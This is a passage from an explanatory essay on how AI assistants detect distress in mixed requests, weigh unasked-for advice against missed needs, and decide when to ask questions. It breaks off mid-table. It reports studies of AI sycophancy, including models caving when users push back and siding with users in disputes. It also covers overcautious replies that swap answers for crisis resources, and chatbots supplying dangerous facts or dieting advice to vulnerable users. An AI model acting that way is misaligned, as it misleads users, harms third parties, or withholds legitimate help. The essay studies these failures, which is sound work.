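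Baek and colleagues then looked at how chatbots had answered these messages. About one message in six in the largest collection was long but contained little the assistant could use, such as a page of background about a business with no clear question. By the researchers' automatic coding, chatbots directly answered only 19% of such messages across all the collections, compared with 67% of ordinary ones. This difference is uncertain, though, because one of the two human annotators saw no drop in direct answers, which the researchers attributed to a loose reading of the instructions. Chatbots asked a clarifying question after 8.1% of these long, uninformative messages, only slightly more than the 6.7% for ordinary ones, but after 11.9% of short, vague, personal messages. They seem to notice a vague request more readily when it is short.

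### Splitting a mixed request

A system can separate the instrumental request in a mixed message from the text around it, instead of giving the whole message one label. Suppose a user writes: "Missed my flight to Athens, I feel like such an idiot. My sister gets married at 2 tomorrow. The next one leaves London at 6:40 and takes 3 hours 50. What time does it land?"

The core of the request is the landing time. The system can find out what belongs to the core by removing each part of the message in turn and checking whether the correct answer would change.

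| Part of the message | Does the landing time depend on it? | What else it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Missed my flight to Athens | Yes, because the destination sets the time zone | The user may need to rebook |
| I feel like such an idiot | No | The user is upset with themselves |
| My sister gets married at 2 tomorrow | No | The user has a deadline |
| Leaves London at 6:40 and takes 3 hours 50 | Yes | Nothing more |

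The flight lands at 10:30 London time. Athens is two hours ahead, so the answer is 12:30. A system that ignored the whole first sentence as an outburst would discard the destination and could easily answer 10:30. The user would then think they had three and a half hours to reach the wedding when they had an hour and a half.

The wedding doesn't affect the landing time, but it raises the unasked question of whether the user will get there in time.

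This method works only when the core request can be answered without the rest of the message. If the message had ended with "Should I even bother going?", the system would have had to consider the user's feelings and their relationship with their sister.

### Routing messages by detected distress

OpenAI has used this kind of detection in ChatGPT to decide which model answers. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between quick models and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of "acute distress", would soon go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI's stated reason was that reasoning models follow its safety guidelines more consistently.

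By late September the company was testing the system, and users of an older model, GPT-4o, had reacted strongly. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the router worked message by message, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). He described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which, as The Decoder pointed out, covers much more than acute distress. A topic is also a poor guide to a user's state of mind, since a student writing an essay about grief may be cheerful.

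In the terms of the aviation research, this was an indirect mode change with weak feedback. The user had picked one model, the system substituted another because of how it classified a message, and the user had to ask to find out. The switch applied to the whole message, so if an upset user included a sum, a different model would work it out, and the emotional wording could in principle affect the result. A reasoning model would probably do the sum better, if anything, but the user would not know why two similar questions were handled differently.

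According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on 3 October the router began sending messages that show distress to GPT-5 Instant, OpenAI's quick model, unless the user had chosen a reasoning model. OpenAI had updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress better and considered it as good as the reasoning model on these messages, so it made the switch to give faster replies. Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) confirmed that the company was moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and acknowledged that catching enough of them means accepting some false alarms.

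In February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, along with both GPT-5 models that had been receiving the rerouted messages. The release notes up to 18 August 2026 don't announce an end to the routing or describe a replacement. The October update had already moved some of the detection into the model that writes the reply, which leaves less for a separate router to do. This also makes the detection harder for users to notice, because the same model answers either way and they can't learn anything by asking which model is active.

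## What happens when the assistant misreads the user

OpenAI accepts some false alarms in order to catch messages that show suicidal thoughts. That makes sense if a missed message does far more harm than a false alarm, as it clearly can in a crisis. Most misreadings are less dramatic, though, and some of the harmful ones involve advice the user was glad to get.

### Correct answers that missed the need

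In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested how chatbots respond to factual questions from people who may be in danger. The team, which included a psychiatrist, wrote ten short messages, two for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, delusions, mania, and obsessions and compulsions. In one, the writer says they have just lost their job and then asks a factual question. Taken literally, the message is a request for information with a sentence of background. Anyone might ask the question out of curiosity, but a suicidal person could use the answer.

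Each message had a yes-or-no check based on clinical guidelines. A reply to this one failed if it supplied the facts. To get the best out of the models, the researchers gave them standing instructions that summarised the guidelines' advice on good therapy.

On average, the models still replied inappropriately at least 20% of the time. Sixteen human therapists replied appropriately 93% of the time. The models were almost perfect on mania and about 80% right on suicidal thoughts, but GPT-4o and the largest Llama model were right only about 45% of the time on delusions. Five publicly available therapy or companion chatbots replied appropriately to about half the messages.

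Adding a line of concern isn't always enough. In one of its failures, GPT-4o offered sympathy about the job loss, suggested a mental health professional, and then gave the information anyway. Putting the information first and the concern below it wouldn't help, because the information is the dangerous part. Withholding it doesn't break tone invariance, since the assistant would be responding to the fact of the job loss rather than to the user's mood.

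All ten messages pointed to a symptom, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the same models mistake a harmless question for a crisis. A model that refused every such question would have passed this item.

### Tests of newer models

Rosebud, a company that sells an AI journal, sent this message and four others to many models, ten times each. According to Rosebud's *Introducing CARE*, models in the first round answered this message literally 86% of the time. The latest results, which include models from 2026, are better. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4.7 had no critical failures in 50 replies. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 4% of replies, Claude Sonnet 5 in 6% and GPT-6 Astra in 18%, compared with 40% for GPT-4o.

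The test has only five messages, so a model that always fails one and passes the rest has a 20% failure rate. Moore and colleagues' message has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on it. Rosebud's scoring is biased too. Another of its messages asks a factual question about suicide for a psychology class, and a reply with any usable facts fails even if it offers a helpline. That rule is defensible for a journal app, but a psychology student with an essay due would find a passing reply intrusive.

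Larger tests show similar progress and gaps. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) describes work by Transluce, a nonprofit that simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users in crisis. Newer models were far less likely to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. They often urged the user to seek support and provided the requested material in the same reply.

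Assistants are more likely to misread users who hint at a problem than users who state it. Mpathic had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, and it tested six leading models on these and on conversations about eating disorders. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models handled explicit risk better than indirect signs, and did worse on eating disorders, where the sign may look like ordinary dieting. Leading labs pay Mpathic for advice on this problem, so it has a financial interest in finding it. Common Sense Media, which doesn't sell such advice, also found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI overlooked indirect signs, which it called "missed breadcrumbs".

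Most of these tests concern people who are talking about their troubles, but users are at least as likely to reveal a trouble while asking a chat assistant for help with an everyday task. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) uses a script in which a young person wants help with a text to a friend, a photo caption, a meal and the money left after rent. Five of the 25 messages also contain a cue that something may be wrong. This is much closer to the mixed requests people actually send. However, the script stays the same whatever the model replies, so it can't show whether a well-placed question would have led the user to say more.

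Even specialists disagree about the right reply. In *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026), three peer-support workers and three clinicians labelled the same 30 cases of distress, recording what each message meant and which kinds of reply it called for. On average, two clinicians shared about 55% of their combined labels, and two peer-support workers about 51%. Ten experts who reviewed the labels stressed asking a question when a single message leaves the situation unclear, and warned against treating refusal or referral as right for everyone. Two competent professionals could therefore disagree about some of what these benchmarks count as a missed need, though not about supplying dangerous facts to a suicidal person.

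### When the setting should have been enough

The model has to infer the danger in the job-loss message, but in 2023 a chatbot missed a need that its setting made obvious. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, was closing its helpline and promoting a chatbot called Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. According to WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Tessa soon gave her a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit.

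A slimming club might give the same figures, and they would be unremarkable for many adults. Maxwell objected that focusing on weight loss feeds the illness. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

The researchers who built Tessa had restricted it to prewritten replies because they thought AI was not ready for these users. Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, later added a feature that generated new answers. Cass says NEDA's contract covered the change, while NEDA says nobody told it. Generated text may not explain all of Tessa's bad advice. In October 2022, NEDA had forwarded screenshots from another specialist, whom Tessa had told to choose fruit over chips. Cass says that advice was prewritten, and the researchers deny writing it.

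The exchanges that became public came from specialists testing the chatbot, so they don't show how many people with eating disorders received such advice or how it affected them. The specialists recognised the advice as harmful, but someone actively ill with an eating disorder might well have found it helpful.

General-purpose chatbots have the same difficulty judging who the user is, but they lack the same clue. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* found that their eating advice ranged from a balanced diet to restricting food. A chatbot can calculate a calorie target, but whether it is safe to provide one depends on who is asking.

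### Sympathy, advice and warnings nobody asked for

Research on conversation between people gives good reason to expect that intrusions will annoy users. Goldsmith and Fitch found in 1997 that people may hear advice as caring or as "butting in". In a 2003 experiment by Deelstra and colleagues, temporary office workers tended to react badly when a colleague gave them help they hadn't asked for, though less so when they couldn't have solved the problem alone.

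Giving people advice they didn't ask for implies that they hadn't thought of it themselves. This may bother them less when it comes from a chatbot, whose opinion of them matters less than a colleague's, but a chatbot can do it 30 times a day, more often than any colleague could.

Unrequested praise can wear people out in the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users heavily, then began withdrawing it three days later. Fortune reported complaints that the flattery made it unhelpful as well as ridiculous. The journalist Kelsey Piper guessed that flattering answers win when testers compare two replies side by side, but that users hate flattery once it is everywhere. If that is right, a developer could train a model to intrude on users without noticing, because each test shows only one instance of the flattery. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with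 sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that the update had also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Users also complain about warnings. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, some users objected that its replacement, GPT-5.2, was cold, and blamed this partly on added guardrails meant to detect possible health concerns, according to Fortune (2026). Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. They wanted a warm assistant without the supervision, not a neutral instrument, which suggests that people can dislike an assistant's additions while enjoying its tone.

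At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 60-word paragraph of sympathy takes 15 seconds to read, which is longer than the diner needed to read "11.52". The loss of trust is harder to measure but probably greater than the loss of time. A user who has skipped 20 needless warnings is likely to skip the next one as well, so repeated intrusions can cause the user to miss a warning that matters.

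A more serious intrusion replaces the answer instead of following it. In the EMOFACT test, which a later section covers, models responded to some medical questions with crisis resources instead of answers. For *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), 43 therapists and trainees assessed an open model. The paper warns that withdrawing from a conversation when someone signals suicide risk may leave them feeling dismissed or abandoned and discourage them from seeking further help. A referral also does little for someone who can't use it, and Anthropic found people telling Claude that they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional.

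An assistant that intrudes less usually misses more users who need help, but one that recognizes need poorly can make both errors. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes a study of veterans in which three older chatbots underrated the most acute cases and overrated the least acute, compared with mental health professionals. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites research in which chatbots sometimes showed crisis resources in lower-risk scenarios and missed more obvious cases of high risk. Better recognition could reduce both errors, so reducing intrusions doesn't always have to mean missing more users who need help.

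### Solutions for people who shared a feeling

An assistant can notice distress and still misjudge what the person wants. When a friend says they feel like a failure at work, a five-point plan for asking for a raise is usually the wrong first reply. Chiu and colleagues found in 2024 that language models acting as therapists tended to offer solutions when clients shared feelings. Moore and colleagues summarize that study as finding that the models behaved more like low-quality therapists than high-quality ones.

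Later findings are more mixed. Moore and colleagues also cite a comparison in which models followed the guidelines of cognitive behavioural therapy (a structured treatment) more closely than human peer counsellors did, but showed less empathy and cultural understanding. In their own test, a client expressed the delusion of being dead. All the models invited the client to say more rather than rushing to a solution, but none said that the client was alive. So "listen and don't advise" doesn't work as a general rule either.

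An encouraging reply can also misread the user. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* quotes a user who told Tessa that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements. Tessa told them to "keep on recognising your great qualities", which was friendly but bore no relation to what they had written.

Newer models also seem able to sound friendly without recognising what is wrong. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared GPT-4o with the later GPT-5-mini. In one scenario, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm was in acute distress. GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, when the teenager was disclosing the problem, and in two of the five runs it failed to recognise the crisis at all. GPT-5-mini's average never fell below 7.8. Empathy scores were similar across the models. Five runs of one scenario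 can't establish much about either model, but the result suggests that a sympathetic reply is weak evidence that the model has understood the situation.

In October 2025, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to reduce the share of ChatGPT's replies that fell short of its own standard in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. The standard covers recognising distress, calming the conversation and pointing people to professional care. Recognising whether the user wants a solution or a listener is a separate problem, and it comes up in far more conversations than crises do.

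### The risks of becoming an advisor by mistake

If an assistant mistakes a feeling or a passing remark for a request for advice, it starts giving opinions on a situation it knows little about. It has heard only one side, and the user may be upset and hoping for agreement, so a sycophantic response is likely to do harm.

Anthropic's April 2026 study measured how often this happens in requests for personal guidance, defined as conversations where people ask what they specifically should do in their own lives ("Should I…?"). It excluded requests for objective information and for opinions in general terms. The researchers sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April, kept about 639,000 from distinct users, and found roughly 38,000 that met the definition. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance.

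An automatic classifier then checked the conversations for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion to the merit of an idea, and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of all conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships accounted for the largest number of sycophantic conversations, and multiplying the shares suggests that they made up about a third of the total. Typical failures were agreeing that an absent partner was in the wrong, and helping a user see romantic interest in ordinary friendliness.

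Claude agreed with users more often when they argued with it, at a rate of 18% in conversations where the user pushed back and 9% in those where the user did not. These figures imply an overall rate slightly above the reported 9%, since people pushed back in at least 15% of conversations. Pressure may not explain all of the difference. People pushed back most often about relationships, in 21% of those conversations, and relationship questions have no set answers that would help a model keep its position. Anthropic thinks that training Claude to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder to stay neutral when it has heard one side of a story and the user is objecting.

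The company trained Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview on scenarios built from the ways people had pushed back. To test the new models, it gave each one the first part of real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic, presented the earlier replies as the model's own, and graded what it wrote next. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and both new models improved across all the subjects.

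In one of these conversations, a user asked whether their texts came across as anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 still said the texts were not clingy, and pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Opus 4.7's response is a good example of how an advisor can use someone's feelings as evidence without letting them determine the conclusion.

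The improvement is encouraging but hard to interpret. Anthropic says it can't attribute the change to the new training data, because much else changed between the models. Choosing conversations in which older versions had failed may also have made the newer versions look better by comparison. The grader was another Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, and people checked only a small subset of its work on feedback data.

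#### What agreement does to the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that can show whether advice changes people's minds, which Anthropic's transcripts can't. The researchers first compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

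In two of the experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in such a dispute and read a reply that endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds of live chat discussing a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or a nonsycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic one felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise, change their behavior or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

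Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted their source more, and were about 13% more inclined to return to it. Anat Perry, a social psychologist who wrote a commentary on the study, told Scientific American that advice from real people causes friction, which feels bad but teaches us something (*AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*).

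The live chats were about participants' real conflicts, and unlike in the imagined disputes, nobody established who was at fault, so some of those who declined to apologise may have been right. The study also measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not what they went on to do.

In the experiments, some participants received a warm, human-like reply and others a flat, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, so a machine-like tone doesn't make bad advice safer. The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. An assistant can do a subtraction without endorsing anything, but if someone describes a quarrel and asks whether they were right, an assistant that only summarises both positions may have given a verdict without meaning to.

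### Who pays, and who can put it right

Most unrequested advice wastes only a few seconds of the user's time, and the user can see exactly what went wrong. They can skip the advice or tell the assistant to stick to the numbers. A refusal is harder to get around, especially for someone in distress who has already had to work up the courage to ask.

When an assistant misses a user's need, fewer people are affected, but they and their families are hurt far more. The user can correct the error only if they know they needed something else and are willing to ask for it, and someone in a crisis may have wanted exactly the answer they got. Since these errors rarely produce complaints, developers have to look for them, with simulated users like Transluce's or with specialists like Maxwell. Otherwise they may learn about them from a lawsuit. Axios reports that OpenAI, Google and others already face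 several lawsuits over people who killed themselves after discussing suicide with AI systems.

Sycophantic advice from an assistant can also harm someone outside the conversation, such as a partner who doesn't get an apology. That person can't see the chat or correct how it describes them. The user could correct it, but has just received a reply they like and trust. Arguing with the assistant isn't a reliable check either, since Claude was sycophantic twice as often with users who pushed back. Asking a friend would probably work better. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of people mentioned seeking support elsewhere, though others may have done so without mentioning it.

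## How to act when the kind of request is uncertain

An assistant can't avoid every intrusion and every missed need, so it has to decide how much of one to risk to prevent the other. In decision theory, the best option is the one with the least expected loss, which is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. An assistant can apply this rule without knowing what the user wants, as long as it has a rough probability that the user wants advice and a view of how bad each error would be.

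### Waiting, asking and acting

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft Outlook that made this kind of choice. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want the calendar. Based on that estimate, it waited, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment.

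Opening the calendar helps a user who wants it and annoys one who doesn't, so its expected value rises with the probability that the user wants it, while the expected value of waiting falls. The two values are equal at some threshold probability, and above it the program should open the calendar. The program could also ask first. A needless question annoys the user less than an unwanted calendar, but asking is slower than opening a calendar the user wants. With this third option there are two thresholds. The program waits below the lower one, asks between them and opens the calendar above the higher one.

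The thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz noted that the threshold for acting rises when someone is absorbed in another task, because interrupting them is more disruptive, and falls when someone is in a hurry, because failing to help them does more harm. LookOut's users could also set the thresholds themselves. ChatGPT has had a similar control since June 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Users choose whether it asks every time before using a connected app, only before making changes, or only before important changes. That setting covers only actions, so it wouldn't stop the assistant from adding advice when a user asks for a sum.

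If a user ignored its question, LookOut waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. An unwanted paragraph in a chat, by contrast, stays on the screen and in the text that the assistant reads before its next reply.

### Deriving the threshold

A chat assistant that receives what looks like an instrumental request can return the result alone, or add advice, a warning or support. Let p be the probability that the user needs more than the result, M the harm from missing that need, and I the harm from adding something the user doesn't need. The harm is zero when the reply suits the user.

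The result alone is a mistake only if the user needed more, so its expected loss is pM. The additions are a mistake only if the user didn't, so their expected loss is (1 − p)I. The additions are the better choice when

(1 − p)I < pM, which rearranges to p > I / (I + M).

The threshold is therefore p* = I / (I + M), which is Horvitz's threshold for acting, written in terms of losses. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* covers the general problem of making decisions when different errors carry different penalties.

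The threshold p* depends only on how bad it is to miss a need relative to adding something unneeded. If both errors are equally bad, p* is 50%, and the assistant should add something only when the user probably needs it. If a missed need is nine times as bad, p* is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, p* is 1%, and the assistant should speak up even when the user very probably doesn't need it.

### What a flag is worth

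The base rate matters as much as the cues in a message when estimating p. Suppose, using invented figures, that 6% of requests need more than the result, and that a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

Out of 1,000 requests, 60 need more, and the detector flags 54 of those 60. It also flags 47 of the other 940, so about 53% of flags (54 out of 101) are right. Six of the 899 unflagged requests need more, so p for each of them is about 0.7%.

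If the base rate is 2%, the same detector produces 18 true flags and 49 false ones, so only about 27% of its flags are right. The detector works as well as before, but there are fewer real cases for it to find.

The example's two base rates are loosely drawn from real figures. Anthropic found that people sought personal guidance in about 6% of Claude conversations, and in 2025 it reported that 2.9% were affective, meaning that people came with emotional or personal needs. The example instead requires the share of apparent lookups and sums that conceal a need for something more, which nobody seems to have measured.

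The base rate is far lower for crises. OpenAI compares finding them to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the invented detector looked for the 0.05% of messages that OpenAI estimates contain signs of suicidal thoughts, fewer than one flag in 100 would be right. For a suicidal user, M should be far higher than nine times I, the value at which the assistant should ignore such a flag. At 1,000 times I, the threshold drops to about 0.1%, so the flag is well worth acting on.

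Training data can distort these probabilities. LookOut's first classifier learned from about 500 messages relevant to the calendar and 500 irrelevant ones. If only one in 20 real emails concerned a meeting, a program trained on an even mix would greatly overestimate how often users wanted the calendar, unless someone corrected for the difference.

### The result first, then an offer

One of Horvitz's principles is to do less, but do it correctly, when the user's goal is uncertain. When LookOut couldn't work out the time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing an hour. A chat assistant can similarly give the result and then offer more help in one sentence. It might tell the tenant whose rent is going up, "650. I can go through the rest of your budget with you if that would help."

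Suppose every user loses 0.2 by reading the offer, and the offer prevents both larger losses because users who need more accept it and the others ignore it. With M = 9 and I = 1, the losses are as follows.

| Reply | User wanted only the result | User needed more |
|---|---|---|
| Result alone | 0 | 9 |
| Result with full additions | 1 | 0 |
| Result with a one-sentence offer | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The offer is better than the bare result when 9p is more than 0.2, which means p is above about 2%. It is better than the full additions when 1 − p is more than 0.2, which means p is below 80%. Unflagged requests, where p is 0.7%, should therefore get the bare result, while flagged ones should get the offer at either base rate.

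Adding up the losses over 1,000 requests shows how much the detector and the offer each contribute.

| Policy | Total loss at a 6% base rate | Total loss at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Result alone for everyone | 540 | 180 |
| Full additions for everyone | 940 | 980 |
| Offer to everyone | 200 | 200 |
| Full additions for flagged requests only | 101 | 67 |
| Offer for flagged requests only | 74 | 31 |

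Most of the benefit comes from having a detector at all. Responding to a flag with only an offer also changes which detector is best. Suppose a more sensitive detector catches 95% of the real needs but wrongly flags 10% of the other requests. At the 6% base rate, switching to it raises the total loss from 101 to 121 if every flag triggers full additions, but lowers it from 74 to 57 if a flag triggers only an offer. A developer who makes the response to a flag less intrusive can therefore accept more false alarms.

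The extra alertness may not bother other users much. In 2026 OpenAI tested giving ChatGPT summaries of earlier context to help it recognise danger that builds up over time. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

### Where the model breaks down

All the costs above are guesses, but some of the conclusions hold even if the costs change a lot. If a missed need is only three times as bad as an intrusion, the assistant should still make the offer on flagged requests and give only the result on unflagged ones. But if a missed need is 99 times as bad, the offer is worth making whenever p is above 0.2%, so at the 6% base rate the assistant should make it on every request.

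Offers become intrusive when they appear in every reply. In the model, each offer has the same penalty of 0.2, but someone working through 30 sums will find the thirtieth offer more irritating than the first. False flags are also concentrated among certain users. A person who often writes things like "drowning in receipts" might set off the detector several times a day, while a terser colleague never does. An assistant should therefore treat an ignored offer as evidence that the user doesn't want one, and not repeat it until the user adds something new.

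The assumption that the offer prevents every missed need is even more doubtful. In one part of *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), only one of ten participants directly answered the clarifying questions that an AI placed in or after its long health answers. Some hadn't noticed them, and one took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". The study was tiny, and a single sentence under "650" is much easier to see than a question in a long reply. But if only one in ten of the users who needed more accepted the offer, it would not be the best choice at any value of p.

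For flagged requests at the 6% base rate, an offer beats the full additions only if about 19 in 20 of the users who need more accept it, because each missed need is weighted at 9. If a missed need were no worse than an intrusion, about half would be enough. Offers therefore suit mild needs, or cases where the assistant can't tell what kind of help would be useful. When the need is serious and obvious, the assistant should say directly what the user needs to do. Someone who has swallowed a handful of tablets should read "get medical help now", not an offer to discuss the risks. When the result itself is dangerous, as it was for the user who had lost their job, the assistant should not give it first.

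The users also differ from one another, and the rule minimises only the average loss. Under the best policy above, the six people whom the detector missed bear 54 of the 74 points of loss. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, found the same problem in a mathematical model of a system that guesses what users have left unsaid. The model has two groups with opposite tastes and some individual variation, and each question reduces the user's benefit by as much as one correct guess adds. Under some conditions, the best policy on average was to ask nothing. The guesses then favoured the larger group, and people with unusual preferences got worse results. A designer who cares about those people as well as the average should make the assistant ask more.

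### When a question is worth asking

A chat assistant can ask a question before it answers, which was Horvitz's middle option. A clarifying question is useful when the answer would change what the assistant does next. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) argues that a question has no value as a source of information if the answer can't change what the system believes, what it has permission to do, or how good its options are. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) similarly proposes that models ask only when the answer will change the result.

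This rules out asking most questions before a calculation. 15% of 2,340 is 351 whatever the user says about their day, so the assistant should give the answer first and ask any questions afterwards. But if a user asks what time a flight lands and leaves out the destination, the assistant may have to ask, because the time zone affects the answer.

A question is worth at most the expected loss of the reply the assistant would give without asking. On the figures above, an unflagged request would get the bare result, with a loss of 0.06, so hardly any question is worth the trouble. A flagged request would get the offer, so the limit is the offer's loss of 0.2. If the assistant could choose only between the bare result and the full additions, the limit would rise to 0.47 for a flagged request at the 6% base rate, and to 0.9 for a request with p exactly at the 10% threshold.

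People seem to follow a rough version of this rule. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 125 participants chose how to answer questions such as a bar customer's "What drinks do you have?" They tended to read out the whole list when it was short, and more often asked what the customer wanted when it was long and the customer's taste was unclear. In a second experiment, participants were more inclined to ask when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, than when it meant opening the wrong kitchen cabinet. The seriousness of the mistake had a fairly small effect. Whether participants had any doubt at all mattered more, and going from two possible cabinets to three made no detectable difference.

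People also often act before they ask. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working on a task together rarely asked about ambiguous wording. They mostly asked questions after they had done something, to check that it was right. This closely resembles giving the result first, but the language models in the study didn't do it.

### Whether models know when to ask

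Language models have tended to ask too few clarifying questions. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which could refer to several films. When they asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly said yes for 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they asked for an answer instead, even the models that requested clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less often.

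The evidence is mixed on whether the models knew about the ambiguity and hid it, as the paper's title suggests. Many of the same models also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous, so they may partly have been agreeing with the suggestion in the researchers' prompt. The models were old by 2026, with GPT-4.1 among the newest.

Newer models have a related weakness. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on problems with up to four missing facts. The models could request one fact at a time and had to decide when they had enough. They usually detected that something was missing but underestimated how much, and they often stopped asking too soon. In logic problems that lacked two facts, their estimates of the number missing were too low about four times as often as too high. Giving them the correct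 number helped only slightly. These problems have one right answer and a definite list of missing facts, so judging whether a user wants comfort is probably harder.

Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) recorded 300 sessions in which three models worked on office tasks and could ask questions. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked far more often than Claude, and its questions were more specific, but it succeeded in 3% of its sessions, compared with 11% for Claude. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the questions did harm.

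Having the model calculate the value of each question seems more promising. In a method from Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, the model works as follows:

1. It lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It proposes several questions and predicts the likely answers to each.
3. For each question, it estimates how much better its final choice would be once it had the answer, and subtracts the cost of asking.
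4. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts at once if no question is worth its cost.

Dong and colleagues tested this approach with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. The approach matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the researchers chose how much to penalize questions and reward correct answers, for example by making a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal. The result shows that a model can weigh these values sensibly when it is given them. A chat assistant would first have to estimate how much a question would inconvenience its user.

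### What questions cost users

Asking questions takes time and can annoy users, and developers treat unnecessary questions as clutter. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) advertises that the new default model "asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions". But users may hardly mind relevant questions, and the larger drawback may be one they don't notice.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions in each task. Each person received three replies, two of which broke a stated requirement. In one task, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves, then recommended one that suited their answer but would take two weeks to arrive.

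Participants who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, and few found answering an effort. They also spent less time reading the reply than participants who had not been asked anything (55 seconds on average, compared with 81) and accepted more of the faulty replies unchanged (52%, compared with 39%). They accepted more of the correct replies too, so part of the effect was that they objected less in general. Those who answered questions accepted 60% of replies with an error on a subject the assistant had asked about, and 43% of replies with an error elsewhere.

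The questions also made the replies more personal, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal reply. No participant had to live with the apartment or the lock, and people with something at stake might check more carefully. Even so, when an assistant asks about a user's circumstances before doing a calculation, the user may take the questions as a sign that the figures are right. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the system itself should run extra checks on the parts of an answer it has asked about, since users are less likely to catch mistakes there.

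## Whether emotional wording changes the answer

A user who types "I'm at the end of my rope, what is 15% of 2,340?" should get the same answer, 351, as one who asks calmly. Researchers have run enough experiments to show roughly when models answer both users the same way.

### How to test for it

To test tone invariance, researchers change only the emotional wording of a question with a known answer and compare the replies. The usual measure is the change in mean accuracy, which is the share of questions the model gets right with the emotional wording minus the share without it. A more revealing measure is the flip share, the share of questions whose answer changes between the two versions.

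An invented test of ten questions shows how far apart these measures can be.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total right |
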